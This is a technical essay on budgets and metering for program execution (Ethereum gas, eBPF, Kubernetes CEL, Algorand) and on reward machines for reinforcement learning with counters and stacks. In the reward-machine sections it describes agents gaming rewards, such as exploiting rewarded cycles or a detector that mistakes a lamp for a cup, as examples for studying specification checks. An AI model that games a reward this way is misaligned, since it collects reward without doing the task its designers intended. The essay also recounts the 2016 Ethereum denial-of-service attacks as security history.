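Ethereum measures work in units of gas, which the sender of a transaction pays for in ether, Ethereum's currency. The sender also sets the most gas the transaction may use. *Broken Metre*, by Perez and Livshits, illustrates the prices of early 2020 with a program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the result. The program puts three numbers on the stack at 3 gas each, multiplies for 5, and stores the result in an empty location for 20,000, which comes to 20,014. Every transaction also costs a flat 21,000 gas.

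If the gas runs out, nodes undo everything the transaction changed, but the sender still pays. A contract that calls another can limit how much gas it passes on. If the inner call uses up that gas, nodes undo only the inner call, as the Ethereum Foundation (2014) explained before the launch. A contract that takes the median of nine price feeds can therefore keep working even if an attacker puts an endless loop in one of them.

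The following loop counts down from 10. *Ethereum*, the specification known as the Yellow Paper, charges 1 gas for the instruction that marks where a jump may land.

```
PUSH1 10     3 gas   start the counter at 10
JUMPDEST     1       the loop begins here
PUSH1 1      3
SWAP1        3
SUB          3       subtract 1 from the counter
DUP1         3       copy the result for the test
PUSH1 2      3       the position of JUMPDEST
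JUMPI       10       jump back unless the copy is zero
```

Each round uses 26 gas, so the program uses 263 and the whole transaction 21,263. If the programmer starts the counter at 0 by mistake, subtracting 1 gives 2²⁵⁶ − 1, because the EVM has no negative numbers here, and the loop would in effect never end. If the sender allowed 100,000 gas, the run stops partway through round 3,039. At the median gas price that Perez and Livshits found for late 2019 and early 2020, the correct version would have cost about 3 cents and the broken one about 13.

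*Understanding the Yellow Paper's EVM Specifications* calls the EVM only "quasi-Turing-complete", because it can't run an endless loop without running out of gas.

### What a budget guarantees

A budget guarantees that every run ends, and it also limits how much computation the run uses. This is more useful than a guarantee of termination alone, which would still allow the function that Google's engineers described, whose calls would take 80 trillion years. The time limits that people put on code for grading a model's answers are a cruder kind of budget.

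Limiting a program's running cost doesn't reveal what the program will do. Suppose a contract pays a prize to whoever submits a valid colouring of a certain map in three colours. Checking one colouring takes little gas, but a tool that has to determine whether anyone can ever collect the prize may have to search through 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) colourings for a map of 50 countries.

More generally, we can ask whether some input leads to a bad outcome within T steps. This is decidable, because a program can read only a limited amount of input in T steps and a tool can try every possibility. How hard it is depends on how we write T. In unary, where a million is a row of a million marks, the problem is NP-complete. We can confirm a bad input by running the program for T steps, and T is no larger than the length of the question. The colouring contract shows that the problem is at least as hard as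 map colouring.

Real budgets are written in ordinary digits. A million takes 20 digits in binary, and each further digit doubles the length of the runs a tool must consider. The problem is then complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. Complexity theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, but they only suspect this for the unary version. Solvers can still answer such questions for many real contracts, but the budget does not guarantee an answer.

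A budget also adds a new way to fail, because a run may stop before it has done something necessary. In early 2020 a block could hold 10 million gas. A loop that stored a new record for each of 500 members would have needed all of it for storage alone, so it could not have finished. Nodes undo an incomplete run, so none of the 500 would have got a record, even if the same contract had worked for 50.

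### Attacks on wrong prices

Gas can limit a node's real work only if each instruction's gas cost roughly matches the work it requires. In September 2016 an attacker flooded Ethereum with EXTCODESIZE instructions, which look up the size of another contract's code. Each cost 20 gas but made nodes search their disks. When Perez and Livshits replayed the attacker's transactions, each transaction took 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds on average. During the attack, the network produced blocks at less than half its normal rate.

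A second attack soon followed, using the SUICIDE instruction, which deletes a contract and sends its money to another address. The instruction was free, and nodes created the address if it didn't exist, so the attacker could fill the nodes' memory with new accounts for very little money.

In October the Ethereum Foundation (2016) asked miners to temporarily cut the gas limit of each block to 500,000, and announced two changes to the rules. The first raised EXTCODESIZE to 700 gas and SUICIDE to 5,000, with an extra charge for creating an account. A million gas was now enough for at most 1,428 size lookups, down from 50,000. The second change removed the empty accounts left by the attacks.

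Perez and Livshits found that the new prices tracked storage better. The correlation between gas and storage use rose from 0.775 to 0.907, but the correlation with processor time stayed at about 0.5. Even simple arithmetic had inconsistent prices:

| Instruction | Gas | Average time in nanoseconds | Nanoseconds per unit of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 3 | 82 | 27 |
| Multiply | 5 | 97 | 19 |
| Divide | 5 | 476 | 95 |
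| Raise to a power | About 51 | 288 | 6 |

An attacker who spent gas on division would have used about 17 times as much processor time as one who spent it on powers.

They then searched for slow programs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best candidates. After one generation, it had found programs that ran at 1.25 million gas per second. By generation 243, a program using 9.9 million gas, nearly a full block, took about 93 seconds. Ethereum was then adding a block roughly every 13 seconds, so nodes on ordinary hardware would have fallen behind. On average, the generated contracts were over 100 times slower than typical ones, and all the major node software was vulnerable. The Ethereum Foundation paid a bug bounty of $5,000.

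The 2016 attackers each exploited a single underpriced instruction, which developers could reprice once they noticed it. The genetic algorithm also exploited combinations of instructions. Perez and Livshits found that caching alone could change a program's running time tenfold, so a fixed price can't be right both when an instruction's data is already in memory and when it isn't. These findings are also a reason for caution about the hand-written tests of the Bitcoin operation budget.

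### Repricing up to 2026

Prices that were once right also go out of date. The Ethereum Foundation (2021) explains that finding one account takes eight or nine database lookups at effectively random places on the disk. As the number of accounts grows, those lookups get slower but their gas price stays the same. Ethereum raised such prices again in December 2019 and in 2021.

Increasing the gas charged for an operation can break a contract whose code has not changed. Some contracts receive only 2,300 gas along with a payment, and ChainSecurity reports that engineers found several whose code would need more than that after the 2019 increase. Under metering, a program's meaning therefore depends partly on the gas charges, and two contracts that always compute the same result are interchangeable only while both have enough gas to finish.

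A single price for all kinds of work may be the wrong design. Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, sampled 3,000 blocks a day throughout 2025 from Ethereum and from Base, a network built on top of it that also uses the EVM. Writing to storage used 34.9% of execution gas on Ethereum, while the largest uses on Base included reading storage (29.2%) and computation (24.3%). Ethereum's mix also shifted towards computation as its gas limit doubled during the year. Heimbach and Babel take these differences as evidence for metering each resource separately.

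Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, moves in that direction by metering the creation of new accounts and stored data separately and charging more for it. It also raises the price of reading existing data. *Soldøgn Interop Recap* (Beiko, 2026) reports that developers agreed blocks should be able to hold at least 200 million gas after the upgrade. *Glamsterdam repricings* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) warns that raising the limit without new prices would risk further denial-of-service attacks.

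Developers replayed past transactions to find out what the new prices would break. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) reports that most had exactly the same result, and that most of the problems would go away if the sender allowed more gas. A few contracts may fail however much gas they get, typically because their code contains fixed amounts of gas or behaves differently depending on how much is left.

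In October 2026 Ethereum's developers postponed a trial on Hoodi, one of its test networks, to investigate how the new gas prices affect existing contracts. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that security reviews raised roughly 200 issues, none critical, and that the developers left the prices unchanged. The main network has no activation date yet. After ten years of corrections, it seems right to treat gas prices as measurements that need repeating, as *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends.

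### eBPF: checking programs before they run

Linux instead checks eBPF programs before running them. Users load these programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do things like filter network traffic, and a program that got stuck there could freeze the machine. A component called the verifier traces the paths a program could take to check that it ends and uses memory safely. The verifier rejects any program it can't confirm is safe, including some harmless ones.

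At first the verifier rejected all loops, so programmers had the compiler write out a loop's body once for each iteration. Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf*, introduced bounded loops, which the verifier checks by simulating them one iteration at a time. The check always ends because the verifier gives up after a million instructions, as a reader pointed out under LWN's *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel* (2019). Two nested loops of 500 iterations each, with four instructions in the inner one, are enough to reach that limit.

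Later versions of Linux let programs run longer loops without the verifier simulating every round. The eBPF Docs describe a built-in function, added in version 5.17, that runs a piece of code up to about 8 million times. The function is sure to stop, so the verifier doesn't have to check each round. The Linux kernel's *bpf* commit for the `may_goto` instruction adds a hidden counter that ends a loop at run time and works in any ordinary `for` or `while` loop. A later kernel commit replaced the counter with clock readings to allow more rounds.

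Linux now limits how long some loops can run, while the verifier still checks memory safety in advance. When a `may_goto` loop reaches its limit, the kernel doesn't undo anything, and the program leaves the loop and continues with whatever it has computed so far. A program adding up traffic, for example, could report a partial total as though it were complete.

*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) proposes a way for the verifier to approve ordinary bounded loops without stepping through each iteration. Programmers could then write more natural code and still have it checked before it runs.

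### Starlark and Kubernetes: a budget on top of a restricted language

Starlark, the dialect of Python used by Google's build tool Bazel, forbids recursion, even through other functions. Loops can only go through finite sequences, which they can't change while running. Every program therefore ends, but it may take a very long time.

The Go implementation of Starlark lets the application that runs a program set a maximum number of steps. It also has an option that allows recursion and `while` loops. An application that uses both limits how many steps a program can run instead of banning these constructs.

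Kubernetes has kept limits on both the language of its validation rules and the computation they can use. Users can define their own kinds of configuration and attach rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL). For example, `self.minReplicas <= self.maxReplicas` requires the minimum number of copies to be no larger than the maximum. *KEP-2876* explains that checks comparing several fields would otherwise need a webhook, which is a call to a separate program. The Kubernetes server runs CEL rules itself, so they don't depend on another service being available.

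CEL is deliberately not Turing-complete, so the Kubernetes server can calculate the most computation a rule could need before accepting it (Kubernetes, 2022). The server also measures computation while rules run. Kubernetes' *cel* (2024) lists limits of a million units of computation for one expression, which takes roughly a tenth of a second, and ten million for a whole set of checks.

A rule's worst case can take far more work than its usual one. A rule that compares every pair of items in a list makes about 100 comparisons for ten items, but if its author hasn't declared a maximum length, the server has to allow for a huge list. In a conference talk, Speed (2024) examined fairly simple rules that the server rejected because their worst case was over 100 times the budget. Declaring a maximum usually helps, but Red Hat recorded a bug in which the server ignored the declared maximum for fields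 that can hold either a number or text, and so rejected harmless rules.

Kubernetes has also undercounted the work that rules require. A rule can check whether a user has permission to do something, and developers deliberately assigned this check a high value of 350,000 units. A limit of ten million units should allow 28 checks, but in a Kubernetes discussion a developer reported that 29 did not reach the limit, apparently because of a fault in the code that calculates the units.

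An admission policy is a set of rules for accepting or rejecting requests. Its author can set it to reject a request or let it through when evaluating the rules exceeds the computing budget. If it lets the request through, a safety rule that needs too much computation gives no protection.

### Does metering make languages grow?

Algorand, another blockchain, started with a restricted contract language called TEAL, which had no recursion and could jump only forwards. In CoinDesk's *Algorand 2.0's New Non-Turing-Complete Smart Contracts Are a Feature, Not a Bug* (2019), Algorand's head of product, Paul Riegle, said that most uses didn't need Turing-completeness and that it "adds immense attack surface". Before accepting a contract, Algorand added up the costs of all its instructions and rejected it if the total was over the limit.

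In 2021 Algorand announced loops, subroutines and recursion, and advertised the result as Turing-complete. The same release began counting the cost of each instruction as it ran. The old method couldn't have worked with loops, as a small one shows:

```
int 0
loop:
int 1
+
dup
int 10
<=
bnz loop
```

This adds 1 to a number until it is greater than 10. It contains seven instructions, most likely costing 1 unit each, so the old method would have given a cost of 7 however many rounds it ran. It actually runs 11 rounds and costs 67. With the limit of 700 for each half of a contract, the same loop could run 116 rounds. (The example in Algorand's announcement lacks `dup`, which copies the number. Unless the programmer's own code makes a copy, the comparison uses up the number and the second round fails, however large the budget.)

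Flash, a retired computer scientist, expressed surprise in *TEAL Turing complete or non-turing complete* that TEAL had become Turing complete. He had considered the earlier restriction one of TEAL's strengths, and asked whether Algorand had solved the problems of using a Turing-complete language for contracts. Metering had stopped contracts from running forever, but it had not solved the problem of predicting what they would do.

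Algorand's history suggests that metering speeds up expressiveness creep. The usual safety objection to loops is that they might run forever or use too much shared computing time. A meter that stops every run largely answers this objection. The remaining objection, that loops make programs harder to analyse, is more difficult to explain to users who want the feature. Bitcoin Cash is clearer evidence because its developers deliberately introduced their operation budget a year before loops.

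The same reasoning appears in Ethereum's current debates. *Glamsterdam PFI stand*, a set of notes by developers of the Erigon node software, supports removing a size limit on the code that sets up a new contract, on the grounds that gas can serve as the limit instead. It adds that the worst cases will need some care.

Algorand added loops and the new meter together, so it's unclear from the release which led to the other. According to the announcement, the meter was a consequence of adding loops and subroutines, because with them a call may skip much of the code. But users' demand for larger contracts could have led to both. Metering also isn't necessary for a language to grow, since SQL gained recursion and Terraform gained loops without metering each operation.

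Metering doesn't always lead to loops. CEL has had a budget for years and still isn't Turing-complete, and the Bitcoin proposal with an operation budget also leaves out loops. In both cases, someone needs to know the cost before the run. A Kubernetes server has to accept or reject a rule before it has seen the data, and the owner of a bitcoin wants to be sure they can spend it later. I think this need keeps a metered language from growing, because removing the restriction would break something people use every day.

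## Finite-state reward languages and the code they call, 2018 to 2022

A reward machine needs no gas, because it does one table lookup per step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced these machines so that an agent could use the structure of its reward function to learn faster. A reward machine consists of:

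- a finite set of states, including a start state
- a finite set of events, each of which is true or false at any step
- a transition function, which takes the current state and the events that are true now, and returns the next state
- a reward function, which in the simplest version returns a number for each transition

The labelling function takes the agent's last move and returns the set of events that are true.

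One of their examples pays 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in "no coffee" and moves to "has coffee" when the agent reaches a coffee machine. Entering the office then pays 1 and finishes the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. Suppose the agent starts in the corridor outside the office:

| Step | Move | True events | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
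|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Into the office | office | no coffee | 0 |
| 2 | Back to the corridor | none | no coffee | 0 |
| 3 | To the coffee machine | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| 4 | Back to the corridor | none | has coffee | 0 |
| 5 | Into the office | office | finished | 1 |

The agent makes the same move in steps 1 and 5, but only the second earns a reward.

### Learning from the paired state

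Ordinary reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Q-learning, for example, keeps one estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. If the state is only the agent's position, the same estimate for entering the office applies at step 1 and step 5, so it can't be right for both.

The solution is to treat the agent's position and the machine's state as one combined state. The machine's state records everything about the past that affects later rewards, so the Markov assumption holds again. On a grid of 108 cells, the two unfinished machine states give 216 combined states. Q-learning can then keep separate estimates for entering the office with and without coffee.

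The agent can also reuse each experience by working out what would have happened if the machine had been in a different state. If the machine had been in "has coffee" at step 1, the move would have been the same, because the machine's state doesn't affect how the agent moves, but the reward would have been 1. So before it has ever found coffee, the agent can learn how to finish the task. This requires an off-policy learning method, which can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning with this reuse still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every combined state.

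In their later paper, they tested the method on a simulated running robot that earned 1,000 points for each lap between two markers. With reuse, the robot learned to complete about nine laps in 1,000 steps. Without it, the same learning algorithm was still no better than random after 30 million steps. Reuse takes more computation. Training on ten tasks in another environment took 23.4 hours with reuse and 3.1 hours without it. Reuse also helped much less on a task where the robot had to pass a series of markers and was rewarded only at the last one.

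These gains affect whether the language can stay small. Many people will never run a proof about their reward function, but they will notice if training works much better. SQL users similarly benefit from the optimiser without having to think about relational algebra.

### Checking rewards by searching a graph

To find out whether a reward is reachable, a tool starts at the machine's first state and follows every possible transition. Each transition has a condition such as "coffee and not decoration", so the tool also has to check that some set of events satisfies it. Thirty events have about a billion possible combinations, but a solver can usually find a suitable one without listing them all. The search covers only the machine, so a transition that requires coffee and the office at once passes the check even if they are in different cells and the agent can never be in both.

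To compare two machines, a tool runs them side by side from their start states and visits every pair of states they can reach together. If they ever give different rewards for the same events, the event sequence that led to the difference is a counterexample. If the search finds none, the machines give the same rewards on every sequence.

This test is stricter than training requires. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) extended the machines to random rewards and proved that two machines lead to the same optimal policy if their average rewards match at every step. So a machine that gives a reward of 1 for gold could be swapped for one that gives a random reward between 0.9 and 1.1 that averages 1. An agent's behaviour also may not reveal which machine trained it. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) shows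 how to recover a machine from a policy, but only up to a class of equivalent machines.

A third check looks for cycles that pay repeatedly. One of the 2018 machines rewards an agent for patrolling four locations in order:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting for A | A | waiting for B | 0 |
| waiting for B | B | waiting for C | 0 |
| waiting for C | C | waiting for D | 0 |
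| waiting for D | D | waiting for A | 1 |

The search starts with the only transition that gives a reward, from "waiting for D" to "waiting for A". It then looks for a way back to "waiting for D" and finds one through B and C. The agent can therefore receive a reward of 1 for every round of A, B, C, D, for as long as the episode lasts. If a machine also has penalties, the tool has to add up the rewards around each cycle, which standard shortest-path algorithms can do.

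Here the cycle is the purpose of the task. But someone might add a point for picking up a cup, to encourage the agent. If putting the cup down returns the machine to its start, the same search finds a cycle of picking up and putting down that earns 500 points in 1,000 steps without any deliveries. A tool can list both cycles, but a person has to decide which is a mistake.

Some cycles that look like mistakes are harmless. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the machine's graph to calculate extra rewards that guide the agent, a technique called reward shaping. In the coffee example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gets an extra 0.09 for every step it spends in "no coffee", so the search reports a cycle that pays forever. Breaking a decoration at the start pays 0.9. Both look alarming until we add up the discounted rewards:

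| What the agent does | Total without shaping | Total with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Waits forever without coffee | 0 | 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.9 |
| Breaks a decoration on the first step | 0 | 0.9 |
| Gets coffee on the first step and delivers it on the second | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Shaping adds 0.9 to every total, so delivering coffee is still best. A tool that flags rewarded cycles should compare discounted totals before reporting a cycle as an error.

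### Temporal logic and SPECTRL

Authors can also write a formula and let a tool build the automaton. Linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The coffee task becomes "eventually coffee and, after that, eventually the office; and always no decoration". Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, but Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, warn that the size of the resulting reward machine can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. LTLf is also slightly less expressive than finite automata. For example, it can't describe "an even number of coffees", which a two-state automaton can.

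Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, designed SPECTRL for robots. It has four constructs: achieve a condition, do a task while ensuring a condition, do one task after another, and do either of two tasks. A drone's task might be:

```
achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)
```

SPECTRL's compiler turns the specification into a task monitor, an automaton with registers that store real numbers. The registers record how well the drone has met each condition. If the drone came within 0.2 of q and 0.4 of p, stayed at least 0.5 from the obstacle O and always had at least 3 units of fuel, the four scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 3, and the reward is the lowest of them, 0.5. In tests, SPECTRL learned policies that succeeded at least 97% of the time on every task.

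SPECTRL's grammar makes some checks unnecessary. *DistSPECTRL* (2022), which extends the language to several agents, proves that the only cycles in a task monitor's graph are self-loops and that a final state is reachable from every state. An author therefore can't accidentally create a dead end in the graph, but also can't specify an endless patrol.

### What the machines cannot count

Reward machines can express any reward that depends on the past only through a finite set of regular expressions. This rules out unbounded counting, which the 2018 paper describes as "counting how many times a proposition has been true". For example, a machine couldn't reward a round only if the patrolling agent had completed more rounds than the number of decorations it had broken. The agent's total reward grows with the number of rounds, but the learning algorithm adds it up outside the machine.

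Toro Icarte and colleagues left external memory to future work and suggested combining reward machines with more powerful grammars. Researchers have since added counters and stacks to reward machines.

### Two escape hatches

The labelling function has been an escape hatch from the start. In the released code for reward machines, *rm_environment.py* gets its events from `get_events`, a Python function that every environment has to supply. The function can run any code and, in more recent systems, may call a language model. SPECTRL has the same escape hatch, because a user can define a basic condition as an arbitrary function of the environment's state.

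This code can also bypass the limit on counting. In the mathematical definition, a label depends only on the latest move, but a Python function can keep its own totals and report an event called "more rounds than breakages". The machine would still have a few states and pass every check. However, the combined state would omit those totals, which affect the reward, so the proof that learning converges would no longer apply.

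The second escape hatch is the reward function. In the general definition of 2018, each transition returns a reward function, which calculates a number from the agent's move. The later paper attaches these functions to states instead, which is equally expressive. Only "simple" reward machines return constants. A general machine with a single state can express any reward that depends only on the latest move, so someone could put a thousand lines of scoring code in it, and a reader would learn nothing about the reward from the machine's graph.

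The running robot shows why people want the general version. Besides points for laps, it received a small penalty for large forces, and this penalty depended on the exact action. Simple machines can't express such a penalty, and the method for calculating shaping rewards doesn't work with it. Some analysis is still possible if the author can guarantee a limit on what the outside function returns. For example, the penalty is never positive, so a tool could prove that no lap earns more than 1,000.

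### When the detector is wrong

Suppose a machine waits for the event "holding the cup", then pays 1 when the agent enters the office and finishes. If the detector that reports the cup is sometimes wrong, the results of the checks still hold, but they prove less than they seem to:

| Result about the machine | What it still proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is reachable | Some sequence of labels earns it | That the detector will ever report the cup |
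| Entering the office first pays nothing | There is no reward before the label appears | That there is no reward without a cup |
| No episode earns more than 1 | The same limit, whatever the detector does | That an episode earning 1 included a delivery |
| A rewrite pays the same | Both versions agree when they read the same labels | That either version pays for the right thing |

The limit of 1 is the most useful of these results because it caps what an agent can gain from a mistake. Suppose the machine instead returns to its start after each delivery and rewards the next one too. A real delivery takes 200 steps, including the return trip, so an agent can earn 5 in 1,000 steps. If the detector wrongly reports a cup on 1% of steps, an agent standing in the office waits about 100 steps for an error and collects its reward on the next step. It earns almost 10 in the same time, about twice as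 much as an agent making real deliveries. If a lamp in one corner always looks like a cup to the detector, the agent can stand there and collect a reward every second step, or 500 in all. The graph search would have found the rewarded cycle, but its output would have shown a series of deliveries.

A detector with high accuracy can still be wrong about many of the events it reports. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) considers a coffee detector that is right 99% of the time, both when coffee is present and when it isn't. Only 2 of the grid's 108 cells have coffee. If the agent visited every cell once, we would expect 1.98 correct reports of coffee and 1.06 false ones, so a report is right only about 65% of the time.

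Because a reward machine has memory, a single error can affect later steps. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested agents that had to estimate the machine's state from unreliable labels. One agent mined iron pyrite, mistook it for gold and headed straight to the depot. Another learned to drive through a red light in reverse because its forward-facing camera couldn't see the light.

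Replacing yes-or-no labels with probabilities didn't solve the problem. An agent that gave a cell a 30% chance of containing gold raised its estimate to 51% after digging there twice, as though each attempt were independent, so it kept digging in the same place. The best method trained a model to estimate the machine's state from the whole history, and its agent did about as well as one with perfect labels. But the model needed training examples with the correct machine states, which may be hard to collect for rare events.

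In these experiments, the rewards during training came from perfect labels, and only the agents' own estimates were unreliable. The agents could therefore learn from their mistakes. If the faulty detector had also determined the reward, training would have rewarded the agents for delivering pyrite.

A label can also be accurate but too broad. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes a task with nine rooms in which the agent has to pass through a middle region to reach a goal. The specification's graph shows a path from the middle region to the goal, but part of that region is a trap with no way out. An agent that enters the trap has satisfied the first part of the task but can never finish the second. The paper's tool, AutoSpec, removes such places from the region based on the agent's failed attempts. Anything that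 satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, so the tool can't make the task more permissive.

Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledged that their assumption of perfect detectors was unrealistic for many real problems. Parac and colleagues still called it a key limitation in October 2026. Parac and colleagues' method learns a reward machine from uncertain labels, and its agents did about as well as agents with hand-written machines. But the method assumes the agent always knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a human supervisor is watching.

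## Reward machines with counters, stacks and variables, since 2023

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) used counters to give reward machines the external memory that Toro Icarte and colleagues had suggested. Other researchers have since tried a stack, variables and arithmetic.

### Counting reward automata

A counting reward automaton has finitely many states and a fixed number of counters, each holding a non-negative integer. At each step, the machine reads the current events and tests whether each counter is zero. Its state, the events and the test results determine the next state, the reward, and a constant to add to or subtract from each counter.

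Bester and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which some cells contain letters. The letter A changes to B once the agent has seen it N times, and N varies between episodes. The agent must then see B, followed by C exactly N times. The machine needs only two unfinished states and one counter. If N is 2, it runs like this:

| Event | State afterwards | Counter afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
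| A | counting | 1 | 0 |
| A | counting | 2 | 0 |
| B | matching | 2 | 0 |
| C | matching | 1 | 0 |
| C | finished | 0 | 1 |

As with ordinary reward machines, the agent learns from the environment's state combined with the machine's state, which now includes the counter's value. It can reuse each experience for every other machine state and counter value, and Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy.

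In the first experiment, the agent had to see A N times, then B, then C, then D N times. Over 40 trials, agents with the counting automaton learned this in fewer steps than agents with reward machines. But Bester and colleagues used a separate reward machine, and trained a separate policy, for each value of N. One larger reward machine could have covered every value up to some maximum, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of counters.

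In the second experiment, set in the office grid, the agent had to collect a random amount of mail, make one coffee for each recipient, and deliver everything. The counting automaton needed three non-terminal states and two counters, however much mail there was. The equivalent reward machine needed a state for every combination of stage and counts, and Bester and colleagues had to write complicated algorithms to generate it.

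### The claim to cover every formal language

Bester and colleagues say that their machines can model reward functions expressible in any formal language. Taken literally, this is too broad, because a formal language is any set of strings, and there are more such sets than machines of any kind. Elsewhere the paper narrows the claim to languages that a Turing machine can recognise, relying on the fact that two counters can simulate a Turing machine.

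Even the narrower claim depends on silent transitions, in which the machine changes its state and counters without reading an event. Suppose a task rewards the agent for making a sequence of left and right turns, reaching a marker, and then making the same turns in reverse order. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 turns, and the machine has to be in a different configuration after each one, because each requires a different continuation. But without silent transitions, a machine with three states and two counters that change by at most 1 has at most 3 × 21², or 1,323, configurations after 20 events. More counters or larger constants would raise this limit, but for any fixed machine the number of sequences eventually exceeds the number of configurations.

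With silent transitions, the machine can compute for any number of steps between two events, and it may never finish. If one silent transition leads from state X to state Y and another leads back, an event that brings the machine to X will never produce a reward, and training stops. A tool can easily find this loop, but no tool can find every such fault, because the machine could run any two-counter program between two events.

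The designer therefore has to choose whether to allow silent transitions. Without them, every reward arrives after a single table lookup, but the language is much less expressive than the paper claims. Allowing them makes the language as expressive as the narrower claim says, but a reward may never arrive.

### What changes when episodes have a fixed length

Bester and colleagues cap the length of their training episodes. If an episode has at most 1,000 steps and a counter rises by at most 1 per step, the counter can't exceed 1,000. An ordinary reward machine can give exactly the same rewards if it has one state for each combination of the original machine's state and counter values. For the task with A, B and C, N can be at most 499 for the agent to finish in time, so about a thousand states are enough. For the office task, three states and two counters give 3 × 1,001², or about three million,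 states.

This bound on the counters assumes that there are no silent transitions, which can raise a counter many times between two events. Even with silent transitions, an equivalent finite machine exists as long as the original always produces a reward. With finitely many possible events and a fixed maximum length, there are only finitely many sequences of events, so a machine could have one state for each.

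When episode length is fixed, counters make specifications shorter but don't let authors specify any new rewards. Shorter specifications are still useful because a person can check two states by eye, but would need a program to generate a thousand, and that program may contain mistakes. They also stay the same if episodes later become longer.

Counters help the agent much less. Its combined state includes the counters' values, so a table of estimates for the office task may need entries for the same three million combinations at every position on the grid. Reusing each experience for all of them would be very slow, so Bester and colleagues suggest reusing it only for counter values that have already occurred.

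### One stack instead of several counters

Varricchione and colleagues proposed a more limited extension, partly because of this drawback. Their pushdown reward machine has a single stack. At each step, it reads the current events and the top item on the stack, and may replace that item with a string of new ones. It can also make silent transitions, which read no events, but only when no event-reading transition is possible.

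One stack can simulate one counter, with a marker at the bottom to show when the count is zero. It can't handle the office task, which needs two counts, but it can handle the maze in which the agent must retrace its path from the treasure.

Counters can handle the maze too, but only very inefficiently. Varricchione and colleagues numbered the four directions 0 to 3 and stored the path as a number in base 4. A path of ten steps can be as large as 1,048,575, which the machine has to build by repeatedly adding small constants. They prove that, whatever the encoding, any counting automaton for tasks like the series of turns needs a number of counter combinations that grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

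A full stack can have just as many possible contents. With four directions and at most ten steps, there are 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ possibilities. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that see only the top k items:

| What the policy sees | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| The top item | 5 |
| The top two items | 21 |
| The top three items | 85 |
| The whole stack | 1,398,101 |

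The five possibilities for the top item are the four directions and an empty stack. A policy needs a separate entry for each possibility in every position and machine state, so letting the agent see less of the stack can make learning much easier.

In the maze, the agent needs to see only the top item of the stack, because on the way back that item shows which move to reverse. In another task, the stack holds one to five paint stains, and the agent asks for soap in a single request, with a penalty that grows with the amount. An agent that sees only two items can't distinguish two stains from five. Of five agents that saw between one and five items, only the one that saw all five learned to ask for the right amount every time.

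The paper gives a test for whether the top k items are enough. A tool solves the full-stack problem, then checks that situations that look the same to the smaller policy have the same value and the same best actions. The test therefore requires solving the problem that the smaller policy was meant to avoid. It is also stricter than necessary. If later rewards count for less, a long way back from the treasure has a lower value than a short one, so the maze fails the test even though the top item is enough.

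The main experiments compared different views of the stack, counting automata and agents with no machine at all:

| Task | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| See A N times, then B, then C N times | Top item, full stack, and counters with and without reuse of experience | The top item and counters with reuse did best |
| Retrace a path through a maze | The same four | The top item succeeded in all three mazes, up to 20 × 20. The full stack and counters without reuse succeeded only in the 5 × 5 maze, and counters with reuse in none |
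| Retrace several paths in one maze | Top item and full stack | The top item succeeded in both mazes, the full stack in neither |
| Make eight deliveries | Top item, top two and full stack, with ordinary and hierarchical learning | Hierarchical learning with one or two visible items succeeded, even after training on only four deliveries |
| Touch eight numbered balls, then match them as odd or even in reverse order | Top item, and two neural networks without the machine, one with its own memory | The top item succeeded in both arenas. The network with memory improved only in the smaller one |

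The maze results partly reflect a time limit. Varricchione and colleagues ended episodes that took too long to compute, and they think the counting automata often reached the limit while updating their counters. In the last task, the machine supplied the memory that the other agents had to develop themselves. This is good evidence that a specification helps an agent learn, but not that the specification needs a stack. Varricchione and colleagues recommend choosing between stacks and counters case by case.

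### Variables and conditions

Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, built reward machines on a language for checking the behaviour of running software. In the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), events can carry data, and a specification can store that data in variables:

```
a { let n; b(n) if (n > 2) c else d }
```

This specification requires an event a, then an event b with a number, then c if the number is greater than 2 and d otherwise. After each event, the monitor replaces the specification with what remains of it, much as the .NET engine replaces a pattern with its derivative. If b arrives with the number 3, only c remains. The remaining specification is the state of the reward machine.

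A definition can also call itself with a new number, so there may be infinitely many remaining specifications. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that tabular Q-learning is then not guaranteed to converge, and their experiments use only tasks with finitely many remaining specifications.

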